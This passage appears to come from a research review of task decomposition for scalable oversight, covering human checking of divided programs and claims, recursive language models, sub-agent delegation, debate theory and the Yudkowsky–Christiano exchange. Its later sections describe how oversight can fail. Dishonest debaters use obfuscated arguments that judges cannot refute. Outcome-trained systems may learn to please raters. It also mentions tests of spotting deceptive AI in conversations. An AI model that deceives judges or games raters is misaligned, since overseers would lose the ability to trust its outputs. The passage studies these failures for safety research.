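Each gain corresponds to ten more of the 30 problems. Non-experts with divided programs did slightly better than experts with the originals. They needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to produce programs that passed 68% of the test cases. The benefit was large on problems that took them more than 40 minutes without help and minimal on those that took less than 25.

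How the model divided the program mattered too. One baseline put every loop and "if" statement into its own function, and another used GPT-4 with a few examples from the researchers. Both helped less than the team's own method, which learned from people's experience of repairing divided programs. It rated each division by its "assistive value",

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt,

where T is the time allowed for the repair. A division gets a high value if people fix most of the program early.

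When people compared two divisions without repairing the programs, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of past repairs. A division that looks easy to check may therefore not be, so a developer would have to measure how well people work with it.

The experiment comes close to testing whether people can judge a whole answer, because hidden tests scored each finished program. But the programmers were repairing code that was always faulty, with sample test cases to guide them, and never had to decide whether a program was correct. Wen and colleagues also note that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

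When GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct, dividing the code raised its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. The 42.9% is still below the 50% it would get by guessing.

### Checking a claim one fact at a time

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, tested people's verdicts more directly. They had 233 people decide whether ten claims were true, using passages from Wikipedia and advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. Some participants judged each claim whole. Others first judged three smaller claims within it. For example, a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services was split into whether the agreement is a treaty, whether it was meant to extend the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. Both groups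 had the same passages.

Splitting the claims did not make people more accurate overall. It helped when the AI's advice was wrong, but the extra steps made people rely less on the AI in general, including when it was right. People who judged the smaller facts more accurately were also better at knowing when to trust the final advice. One group also had to rate how useful each passage was, which was meant to make them think harder about each step. This group did worse, and the researchers suspect the extra work overloaded them.

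This was an easy case for decomposition, because a claim of this kind is true exactly when all its parts are true. He and colleagues also used only claims that GPT-3.5 had split correctly. Even so, people who judged the steps did not reach better verdicts on average.

### When the subtasks miss the question

For many oversight tasks, no such rule connects the parts to the whole. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions from eight datasets into an average of nearly nine subtasks each. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, passed the rest to people recruited online, and combined all the answers into a verdict. The team tested this on the questions where the model had been least confident and compared the results with the answers of unaided people.

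Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard expert questions and by 10 on factual questions that require a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and did not improve on any of the three datasets about deception. These figures come from 122 questions, about 15 per dataset, so one question typically changes a dataset's score by around seven points.

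The biggest gain is weak evidence that splitting helped people judge, because people handled only 0.5% of the subtasks about long texts and the model did the rest. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people could see the model's answers to the subtasks, which makes the results harder to interpret. When confidence determined whether to use the human or AI answer, splitting gave no significant advantage over using unaided people.

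The deception results show most clearly how checking every step can fail. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person could therefore have answered every subtask correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition is useful as long as people find each subtask easier to judge than the main task. They expect some subtasks to remain difficult, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming. The gardening questions suggest that this condition is not enough, because the subtasks were easier than detecting deception but their answers did not establish whether deception had taken place.

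### When people copy the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tried to fix this problem in their larger study of oversight tasks. Their assistant, which used Google's Gemini, had to state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. Raters could edit the model's answers, and they filled in the ones it was unsure of. The model could then split unresolved subtasks further, and raters reviewed its final response.

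Committees of raters with this help got 64.5% of items right, compared with 62.5% without it. But on items that Gemini had answered wrongly on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall score still rose because their accuracy went up by 11.5 percentage points on the items Gemini had answered correctly, about 63% of the total. Raters with the help also caught fewer unsafe plans by AI agents, 84.9% of a set of detailed ones compared with 89.7% without it.

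An overseer is most useful when the model is wrong, so oversight can get worse even when the average rises. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational and cannot show that the assistance caused these changes. It also does not separate the effect of splitting a question from the effect of seeing a model's answers. On one dataset of questions about different cultures, the assistant had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

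What an assistant shows people may matter as much as how it splits the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking sentences written by Gemini. The study's AI assistant divided each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence and judged each claim. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided people. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%.

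Overall accuracy was 89.3% when raters judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest. This rose to 91.3% when raters could also see the assistant's search results and quotations. When they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence as well, they trusted it too much. The assistant divided sentences into claims whichever version raters saw, so the experiment does not show how much the division itself helped. As raters improved with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and versions that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate.

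## Whether splitting a task makes language models more capable

Splitting a task can help a model complete it even if the pieces are no easier for people to check. Iterated amplification depends on this improvement, because a model can learn from an overseer working with several copies of the model only if they do better together than the model does alone.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic in some early trials. On the simplest nested expressions, GPT-3 got 15% right when it had to answer at once and 66% when it worked one step at a time. On expressions two levels deeper, the scores were 1.6% and 17%. A harder test used functions defined in terms of other functions, with separate calls to split each question and combine the answers. Splitting helped here too, but accuracy fell from 22% to 0.9% as the functions got deeper. (The example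 prompts may be partly responsible, since one gives f(5) as both 5 and 44.) On multiple-choice word problems with five options, GPT-3 did little better than guessing, whether or not it saw worked solutions. It made so many mistakes on individual steps that a long chain of steps rarely ended in the right answer.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as an intermediate peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model make all of those moves correctly. They cite tests from earlier that year in which leading reasoning models, asked for the whole list of moves, usually succeeded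 with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

A low error rate is not enough for a task this long. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that its first thousand moves are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that all 1,048,575 are correct is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. With a tenth as many errors, the chance would still be only about 10⁻⁴⁶.

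Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, uses a separate call to the model for each move. The call receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, then

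P(MAKER accepts the right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99.9%, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about a thousand times rarer.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. With a lead of eight, a model that got one move in ten wrong could still finish the puzzle about 98% of the time. MAKER finished without an error using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

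Voting works much better on small steps. Two answers count as votes for the same option only if they match exactly, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong has about a 0.004% chance of getting a thousand in a row right. MAKER would have to sample tens of thousands of such sequences to expect one correct vote. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, completing the whole task with a thousand moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

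The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. If a move is hard enough that only 40% of votes are right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of accepting the right move to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. MAKER therefore discards answers that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens, which tend to appear when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Both of the first two votes on a move were wrong more often than chance would predict, and discarding suspect answers made this less common. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

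This works well against error accumulation when the model usually gets each step right and its mistakes vary. It would have helped less with Ought's film-review trees, where several judges already scored every step but tended to believe the same misleading quotations.

MAKER is much weaker evidence that models can split tasks, because the researchers supplied the split, as in the 2018 puzzles. They defined a step as one move and put a winning strategy in every prompt. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately tested whether models can execute a plan and left finding plans for later. In a preliminary extension, some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that schoolchildren are taught a reliable way to split.

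### When one part needs another's answer

In many tasks, some parts cannot start until others are finished. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), a model splits problems itself and marks which parts depend on others. In one example, the task is to take the words Lucy, Abdou and Olivier, replace each with its length plus one, reverse the list, and return the first two items. The model labels the replacement step P-1 and writes the next subproblem as "Reverse the list: {P-1}". A scheduler waits for the answer to P-1, which is [5, 6, 8], and inserts it into the second subproblem. Reversing the list gives [8, 6, 5], and a last call returns [8, 6].

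Each call that splits a problem receives that problem and some general examples, but none of the larger problems it came from. This is much closer to factored cognition than the 2018 experiments, in which every copy of X received the whole puzzle.

The team tested the method with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and compared it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. To keep the computation roughly equal, they let the ordinary method try each problem several times and choose the most consistent answer. In one task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the list, and splitting began to do better between five and seven words. In another, it had to pick one letter from each word and join the letters, and splitting began to do better between 10 and 20 words. Splitting gave no advantage on shorter lists. A model that rarely fails on the whole problem has little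 to gain from smaller pieces, and every split and merge is another chance to make a mistake.

Errors in the pieces often carried over into the final answer, although the model could correct any it noticed while merging. The method also assumes that the parts can be solved one after another. This works for measuring the words in a list and then reversing the list, but it works less well when two parts constrain each other, as in an attack that exploits servers and routers together.

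### Models that write the code for the split

The book-summarization project used a fixed program to cut every book into passages. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had the model write its own program for each task.

A recursive language model, or RLM, is an ordinary model in a setup that stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the input's length, a short sample of it and instructions for using the session. It can write code to search the text, split it and call another model on any piece. These calls can go inside a loop, so a few lines of code may start thousands of them. Their answers go into new variables, and the main model receives only a shortened version of anything it prints. It can keep writing code until it stores a final answer.

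One of the tests, OOLONG, shows why this might help. The model gets a long list of trivia questions and has to work out, for example, whether questions about an "entity" are more common than questions asking for a description. The type of each question depends on its meaning, so a keyword search is unreliable. An RLM can loop through the list, have another model label the questions a few at a time, and count the labels with code.

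Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls. The table shows scores out of 100 on four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions about large collections of computer code
- research questions whose answers lie in several of 1,000 documents
- OOLONG
- OOLONG-Pairs, a version the team created, in which the model must compare nearly every pair of entries

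| Method | Code | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input, in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 nano condenses the text, GPT-5 answers | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode (a coding agent), input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM that cannot call other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
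| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM with three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 can read at most 272,000 tokens, and it scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit. An RLM can handle inputs up to about 40 times that long. But most of the gain on the first two tasks came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. An RLM that could not call other models did nearly as well as the other RLMs, and OpenCode matched or beat the RLM that had one level of calls.

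Splitting mattered more on the other two tasks, where the model had to interpret almost every line. Allowing calls to another model raised the OOLONG score from 36 to 56. On OOLONG-Pairs, each extra level of calls helped. The OOLONG-Pairs text fits easily into GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right, so splitting made the system more capable on this task rather than only letting it read more. Both tests are small, with 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs and 50 in OOLONG.

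Adding a second level of calls did not help every model. It lowered the scores of Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, on three of the four tasks, including a drop from 48 to 26 on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and each level required more code, which created more chances for errors. It would also make thousands of calls for basic tasks without an extra warning in its instructions.

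On OOLONG, an RLM run with one level of calls cost an average of $0.43, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Costs varied greatly because some runs were much longer than others.

Wang (2026) tried to reproduce the results in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with less favorable findings. The study tested two other open models on texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, with 20 questions in each condition. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself, 60 as an RLM with one level of calls and 55 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same three conditions. Wang presents DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 as a large benefit, but also explains that in the run that scored 0, the model had found the answers and written them out at length in the wrong format. The improvement may therefore have had little to do with splitting.

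Without help, both models found a single phrase in a long text every time. As an RLM with two levels of calls, DeepSeek found the phrase 70% of the time, and its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of those in the text.

### Learning to split

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to work this way. They collected runs in which Qwen3-Coder acted as an RLM, removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, and corrected some common formatting mistakes. Then they trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate about 1,000 of the remaining runs. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the training tasks came from an unrelated collection. It also worked more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes.

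This training resembles the 2018 paper's training of H′, the model that imitates how the overseer splits questions. The team concentrated on the main model's decisions because the small calls at the bottom are ordinary requests that a general-purpose model can already handle. Nobody trained a model to give the whole system's final answer in a single step, as X would have to.

When the team varied the examples in GPT-5's instructions, the model's performance on OOLONG depended heavily on how it first tried to divide the task. Examples of good splits helped even when they came from a different kind of task.

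### Delegating to sub-agents

Commercial systems usually split tasks more loosely. A lead model assigns parts of a job to sub-agents and combines their reports. The sub-agents are copies of the same model or different models, each with its own context window and tools. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls a system an "agent swarm" if the lead model creates its sub-agents during the task, gives them different roles and can run them in parallel.

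In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead model divided the work among sub-agents, which found the right names, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

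Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they let a model use enough tokens on the problem. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, they use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and are less effective on tasks such as coding, whose parts depend closely on one another. The 90.2% gain is good evidence that delegation is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work well rather than doing more of it. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' comparison is better on this point because they tried to give both methods similar amounts of computation, though their tasks were far simpler.

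Delegation can also save money. In *Delegent*, Lin (2026) kept a leading model in charge of every task but had it pass supporting work, such as running tests or searching documents, to a small model on the user's own hardware. This reduced the cost of the leading model by 67% on long coding tasks and 59% on searches, with no loss in performance. Using a model small enough for a laptop saved almost as much on coding. Most of the saving came from a short instruction that reserved the main coding work for the leading model. This suggests that even work with closely connected parts can have some parts worth delegating. However, the leading model could already do these tasks, so the benefit was in cost.

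Some developers train the lead model to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys such systems and reports that, among the industrial ones it covers, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a developer that explicitly discloses this kind of training. The lead model can choose to create a sub-agent, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures measure how large the systems can get, not whether 300 sub-agents do better than 100.

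### "Mismanaged geniuses"

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) make the most ambitious case for learned delegation in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*. They argue that current models are already good enough for the next large advance in AI, but that people use them badly. Most systems that combine several model calls follow a plan an engineer wrote for one task, and these plans often break when the model or task changes. The researchers would instead give models a flexible way to express how to split a task, such as code that can call other models, and use computing power to train them to choose good splits.

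Their main reason is that models do best on problems that resemble their training data. A very long or unusual task may look unlike anything a model has seen, even if each of its pieces looks familiar. If choosing how to split the task is also familiar, the system can solve the whole task without any call having to do something new. They describe a model with 4 billion parameters that had to find eight items in a text of a million tokens. As an RLM, it solved almost none of these problems at first, but it solved all of them after reinforcement learning on texts of 32,000 tokens with one item to find.

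Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Models that solved each subproblem in a separate context stayed accurate on problems much longer than those in training, while models that kept all their reasoning in one text failed on problems only slightly longer than those in training. The team also explains this difference with a theorem.

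If this argument is right, two of the biggest obstacles in the earlier experiments no longer apply. The 2018 puzzles needed a hand-written splitting rule, and Ought's volunteers struggled to invent general strategies. A model might learn how to split tasks from a modest number of examples and use that skill on new tasks. Amplification's key assumption would also hold by a wide margin.

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab use LongCoT-mini as a test case. It is a set of about 500 problems, each built from smaller problems that depend on one another and that models can solve separately. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.2 solved.

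| Method | All | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| As an RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| As an RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did far worse than plain GPT-5.2 on math and computer science. It often tried to solve a subproblem by brute force and crashed the programming session. When it did delegate a subproblem, it rarely checked the answer. Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the failed attempts and write hints, including a description of how the problems fit together and a worked example. With these hints, the RLM beat plain GPT-5.2 in every subject.

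Zhang and Khattab see this as evidence that models already had the ability, since one model could write the advice another needed. When they gave GPT-5.2 similar hints without the RLM setup, its answers generally got worse. They conclude that a model may be able to identify the right way to split a task but not to carry it out in a single line of reasoning.

The results better support a weaker version of the argument. Claude Code wrote its hints after seeing attempts at the same problems used for the final score, so the hints may work less well on new problems. Much of the overall gain came from chess and logic, where a model with a programming session can run a solver. In math and computer science, the RLM with hints solved only about six percentage points more of the problems than GPT-5.2 alone. When GPT-5.2 chose its own splits in those subjects, it did worse than without splitting. Training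 may fix this, but the experiment did not include any.

### Why this is not amplification

Iterated amplification and learned delegation can produce very similar trees of questions and answers, but the goal in amplification comes from how a person splits questions and weighs the answers. Learned delegation is outcome-based training applied to a team of models, in which a model chooses its own subquestions and is rewarded for choices that lead to a high final score.

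It works well when the outcome is easy to check, as with a hidden phrase or a chess problem. For the transit system, the developer would have to use a proxy, such as how much a panel of raters likes the plan. A lead model with a hundred sub-agents could become very good at producing plans that raters like, but splitting the work would not correct the raters' mistakes.

People don't need to understand how a model splits a task for the split to help, either. Zhang and Khattab hope that RLMs will eventually make "decisions that we do not understand" but that work much better than human ones. They compare this to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which baffled expert Go players but helped the program win. The rules of Go determined who won that game, but an overseer who couldn't follow how a model had divided up a transit plan would have no such result to check.

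For now, people can often follow how models split tasks. Zhang, Li and Khattab note that the plans of current coding agents tend to be intuitive and easy to describe. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into tiny steps could make AI safer, because each call would have a narrow purpose that people could audit and little chance to cause harm. That is plausible for MAKER, because the researchers designed its steps so that anyone who knows the rules can check them. But training a model for good final results does not reward it for choosing steps that people can follow. Even if the steps were easy to follow, reviewing a single run of the 4,000 steps that Moonshot reports for K2.6 would take about 67 hours at one minute per step.

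## Arguments and theorems about which tasks can be split

Each experiment so far concerned particular tasks and could have failed for its own reasons, such as an inexperienced judge or a model with a short context window. Theorists have asked more generally how much a judge with limited time could oversee, in principle, by looking only at small pieces of an argument, and their first answers were very encouraging.

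### How far a judge with little time can reach

The complexity class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In their 2018 debate paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a judge limited to P as a stand-in for a person. If an expert hands this judge a written proof, the judge can also settle problems in NP, the class where a correct "yes" always has a proof short enough to check. If two experts debate in front of the judge and both play perfectly, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which is almost certainly far larger than NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes.

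A board game shows why the second expert helps so much. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves, with ten choices at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. A written proof would need a reply to each of the ten billion sequences of moves the opponent might try. In a debate, the expert who answers "yes" plays the first player's side, and the expert who answers "no" plays the other. The expert who is right can win however the other plays, so the judge only has to look at the final position of one game.

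Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe an extension to a still larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. They add cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so a dishonest debater can't adjust the meaning of an early statement to suit a later dispute. These results suggested that a debate could reward the right answer whenever there is an argument for it in which a person can follow each step, even if the whole argument is far too large to read. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

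An ordinary language model reasons in one continuous text, which gets longer as the reasoning does. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied models that can call themselves on a subtask, solve it in a separate context and return only the answer. They proved that any computable problem can be split recursively so that each subtask needs exponentially less active context (the text a model must have in front of it at one time) than solving the problem in a single text. If the single text would run to a million tokens, each subtask would need something like 20 tokens multiplied by a constant. They also proved that recursion can do more than any method that manages a single text, such as periodically summarizing it.

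The experiments in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* were more modest. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to reason recursively about Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and did significantly better than leading language models. The team also trained a small model from scratch on exact searches of Go positions, and again recursion made long reasoning more accurate while keeping each context small.

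### A split that exists may be no use to anyone

A textbook construction, simpler and far more wasteful than anything one would actually run, shows why a theorem like this can hold. It uses a very basic computer whose memory is a row of cells. The cell being read also marks the machine's position and state. At each step, the new content of a cell depends only on the old contents of that cell and its two neighbors. The question "What is in cell 40 after step 1,000,000?" therefore splits into three questions, about cells 39, 40 and 41 after step 999,999. Those split in the same way, down to leaf tasks that only require looking up what was in a cell at the start. Each question needs only a cell number and a step number, however long the computation.

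This is a perfect decomposition by the standards of factored cognition, since every worker needs almost no context. But it is hopeless in practice, because limiting the size of each piece does not limit the number of pieces. Each question leads to three more, so tracing a computation of just 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion leaf questions. Workers could avoid most of the repetition by sharing a store of past answers, but then they would no longer work in isolation.

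Finding the split is a separate difficulty. To ask about the cells, you need a program that solves the problem, and nobody has one for a transit system. A theorem about computable problems applies only after someone has turned the question into one a computer could in principle answer. For many of the tasks that motivated iterated amplification, doing that is most of the work.

Even if someone had the program and could pay for the calls, every leaf task would pass inspection without the inspectors learning what the program was for. A person who fills in cell 40 from its three predecessors can be certain of the answer without knowing whether the program is planning a bus network or breaking into a bank.

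### Good people operating a machine they don't understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI alignment, raised this worry about Christiano's proposal in 2018. He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. If you train good people to work the parts of a giant computer by hand, and none of them can see what it is computing, their good intentions can't influence the result. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols, but can't use that fluency to express their own wishes.

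Yudkowsky makes the challenge concrete by imagining copies of a person who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by evening, and then stops. He asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this technique because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use. Either the copies never invent it, or they carry out a larger reasoning process that none of them understands, in which case they can't tell whether that process is using the technique for good or ill.

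Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. On his view, misalignment comes from specific pressures, when a system optimizes for something people don't want. The plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimize for such things, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the method would then face the original problem again. He thought the two of them really disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them experimentally.

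That reply concedes that safety depends on a particular kind of decomposition, in which ability grows and harmful optimization does not. None of the theorems above distinguishes this kind from any other, and later experiments haven't resolved the problem either. The system that solved the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle used calls that required no understanding of the plan, but the researchers who wrote the plan understood it completely. Ought's volunteers had to come up with their own ideas in short turns, which is closer to Yudkowsky's case, but those trials were too small to settle the question.

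Yudkowsky also objected that amplification, unlike a game of Go, has no final score to correct its mistakes. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a serious limit, because he expected people, even when working in short stretches, to eventually reach good enough answers.

The rest of the exchange was about distillation. Yudkowsky's favorite feature of the proposal was imitation. If you reward a program for solving Rubik's Cubes, you can easily check that it solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that beats a particular Go master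 is easier to build than one whose play scholars can't distinguish from the master's. An AI able to copy people that faithfully would already be dangerous, and a looser copy might lose whatever made the person trustworthy.

Christiano agreed almost entirely on this point. He thought perfect imitation implausible and was not relying on it. He was relying on two other things that nobody yet knew how to do: letting a stronger overseer look inside a weaker agent to detect unwanted side effects, and finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst. If either proved impossible, he said, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed. He also thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make it fail, a demanding standard for any method that depends on big trees. His main defense was that most of these problems would also arise in any other approach to alignment.

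### Leaving the meeting early

A different objection starts from how people have ideas. In one picture of the mind, your understanding of a subject consists of many small routines that stay inactive until something relevant triggers them. A programmer can get by with the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because the exceptions come to mind when they matter, without a deliberate search. File paths trigger one routine, code that draws windows on the screen triggers another, and calls to a system library trigger a third.

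A good meeting works the same way. You say nothing for half an hour, then someone proposes what you tried last week, and you tell them that it failed. In factored cognition, according to this objection, you would give your report and leave, so you would not be there to speak up when something you knew became relevant.

The obvious reply is that an overseer can call a worker back, include earlier answers in the new question, and ask whether anything in them looks wrong. A worker can also write up everything learned in an hour for the next one. Defenders of factored cognition consider this a legitimate, though probably inefficient, way to divide a problem. But the more a worker has to read, the less the work has been split. In Ought's programming relay, just reading the notes could use up a player's ten minutes.

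A tree can also look for connections by brute force. If an attack on a network depends on two out of 1,000 facts about it, the overseer can have workers examine every pair, which takes 499,500 questions. For three facts, it takes about 166 million. Someone who knew the network well wouldn't need to go through the combinations, because one fact would remind them of the others. So the objection suggests that a tree may need an enormous amount of work to find what a single mind, or a single model with everything in its context, finds with almost none, though it doesn't prove that such tasks are impossible to split. Film reviews whose evidence was scattered through a whole paragraph were a small-scale example of such tasks.

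The critic who came up with the meeting example was cautiously pessimistic but still thought factored cognition was worth trying. The comparison is more relevant now, because a language model that reads a million tokens at once is much more like the person who stays in the room than anything available in 2018.

### Splits that hide complexity

One proposal for why some tasks split better than others distinguishes "solve this subproblem" from "think about this for an hour". Both produce new knowledge, but the subproblem's solution is short, counting only the part that matters for the whole. An hour spent on a chess position leaves you with many half-connected ideas that you couldn't easily pass on. If you instead ask how good a particular bishop move is, the answer might be "terrible", and you can forget everything you worked out on the way.

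A good decomposition therefore hides complexity. If a software project of 900,000 lines is split well into three parts of 300,000, a team working on one part needs to know how it connects to the other two but can ignore what goes on inside them. Its job is only slightly harder than writing a 300,000-line program from scratch. If the parts are badly chosen, each team has to understand much of the others' work and the advantage disappears.

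This fits the evidence fairly well. In permutation powering, a subtask can do half the work of following an element through 63 steps and return the result as a single number. But when resentment builds slowly over a novel, no short note about one chapter conveys what that chapter adds.

One objection to the proposal uses the example of calculating two very long strings of digits and then combining them position by position. Calculating each string separately is a sensible split, yet the answers can be as long as you like. The reply is that you could shorten each answer by working out the first half of the combined string and then the second, but this may or may not be easier. The person who raised the example had also suggested measuring the total work needed to solve a problem with a given split, including writing out the inputs and any repeated work, which avoids the problem of long answers.

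A second objection came from practical programming. A company that wants a pizza-delivery app doesn't know how many lines of code each part will need. A team building the Android version in isolation would also have a harder job, because it couldn't borrow the iPhone team's design. On this view, good ways to split a task are common, but what makes them good depends entirely on the problem, and you can't find them with a general theory.

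The proposal's author also conceded that people often can't split a topic well until they have thought about it a great deal. This matters more for oversight than either of the previous two points. If it is generally true, the overseer needs to understand much of a task before dividing it, even though amplification was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

### A flaw that nobody can find

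Barnes and Christiano found a problem that remains even when somebody supplies a good split. They tested debate with human judges and debaters, and at first they could counter ordinary tricks by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could keep steering the discussion toward the same question, so the new rules made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for the remaining problem, which they called obfuscated arguments.

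In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of the argument's many steps are wrong. The honest debater can therefore only insist that there is a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater shows that the number is not prime by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks some value X and argues (in slightly simplified form) that the number's smallest factor is not below X, that it is not above X either, and that the number must therefore be prime. One of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to start finding the factors, and the number is useful in cryptography because that is hard. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof that the test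 is reliable, saying that it must contain an error somewhere.

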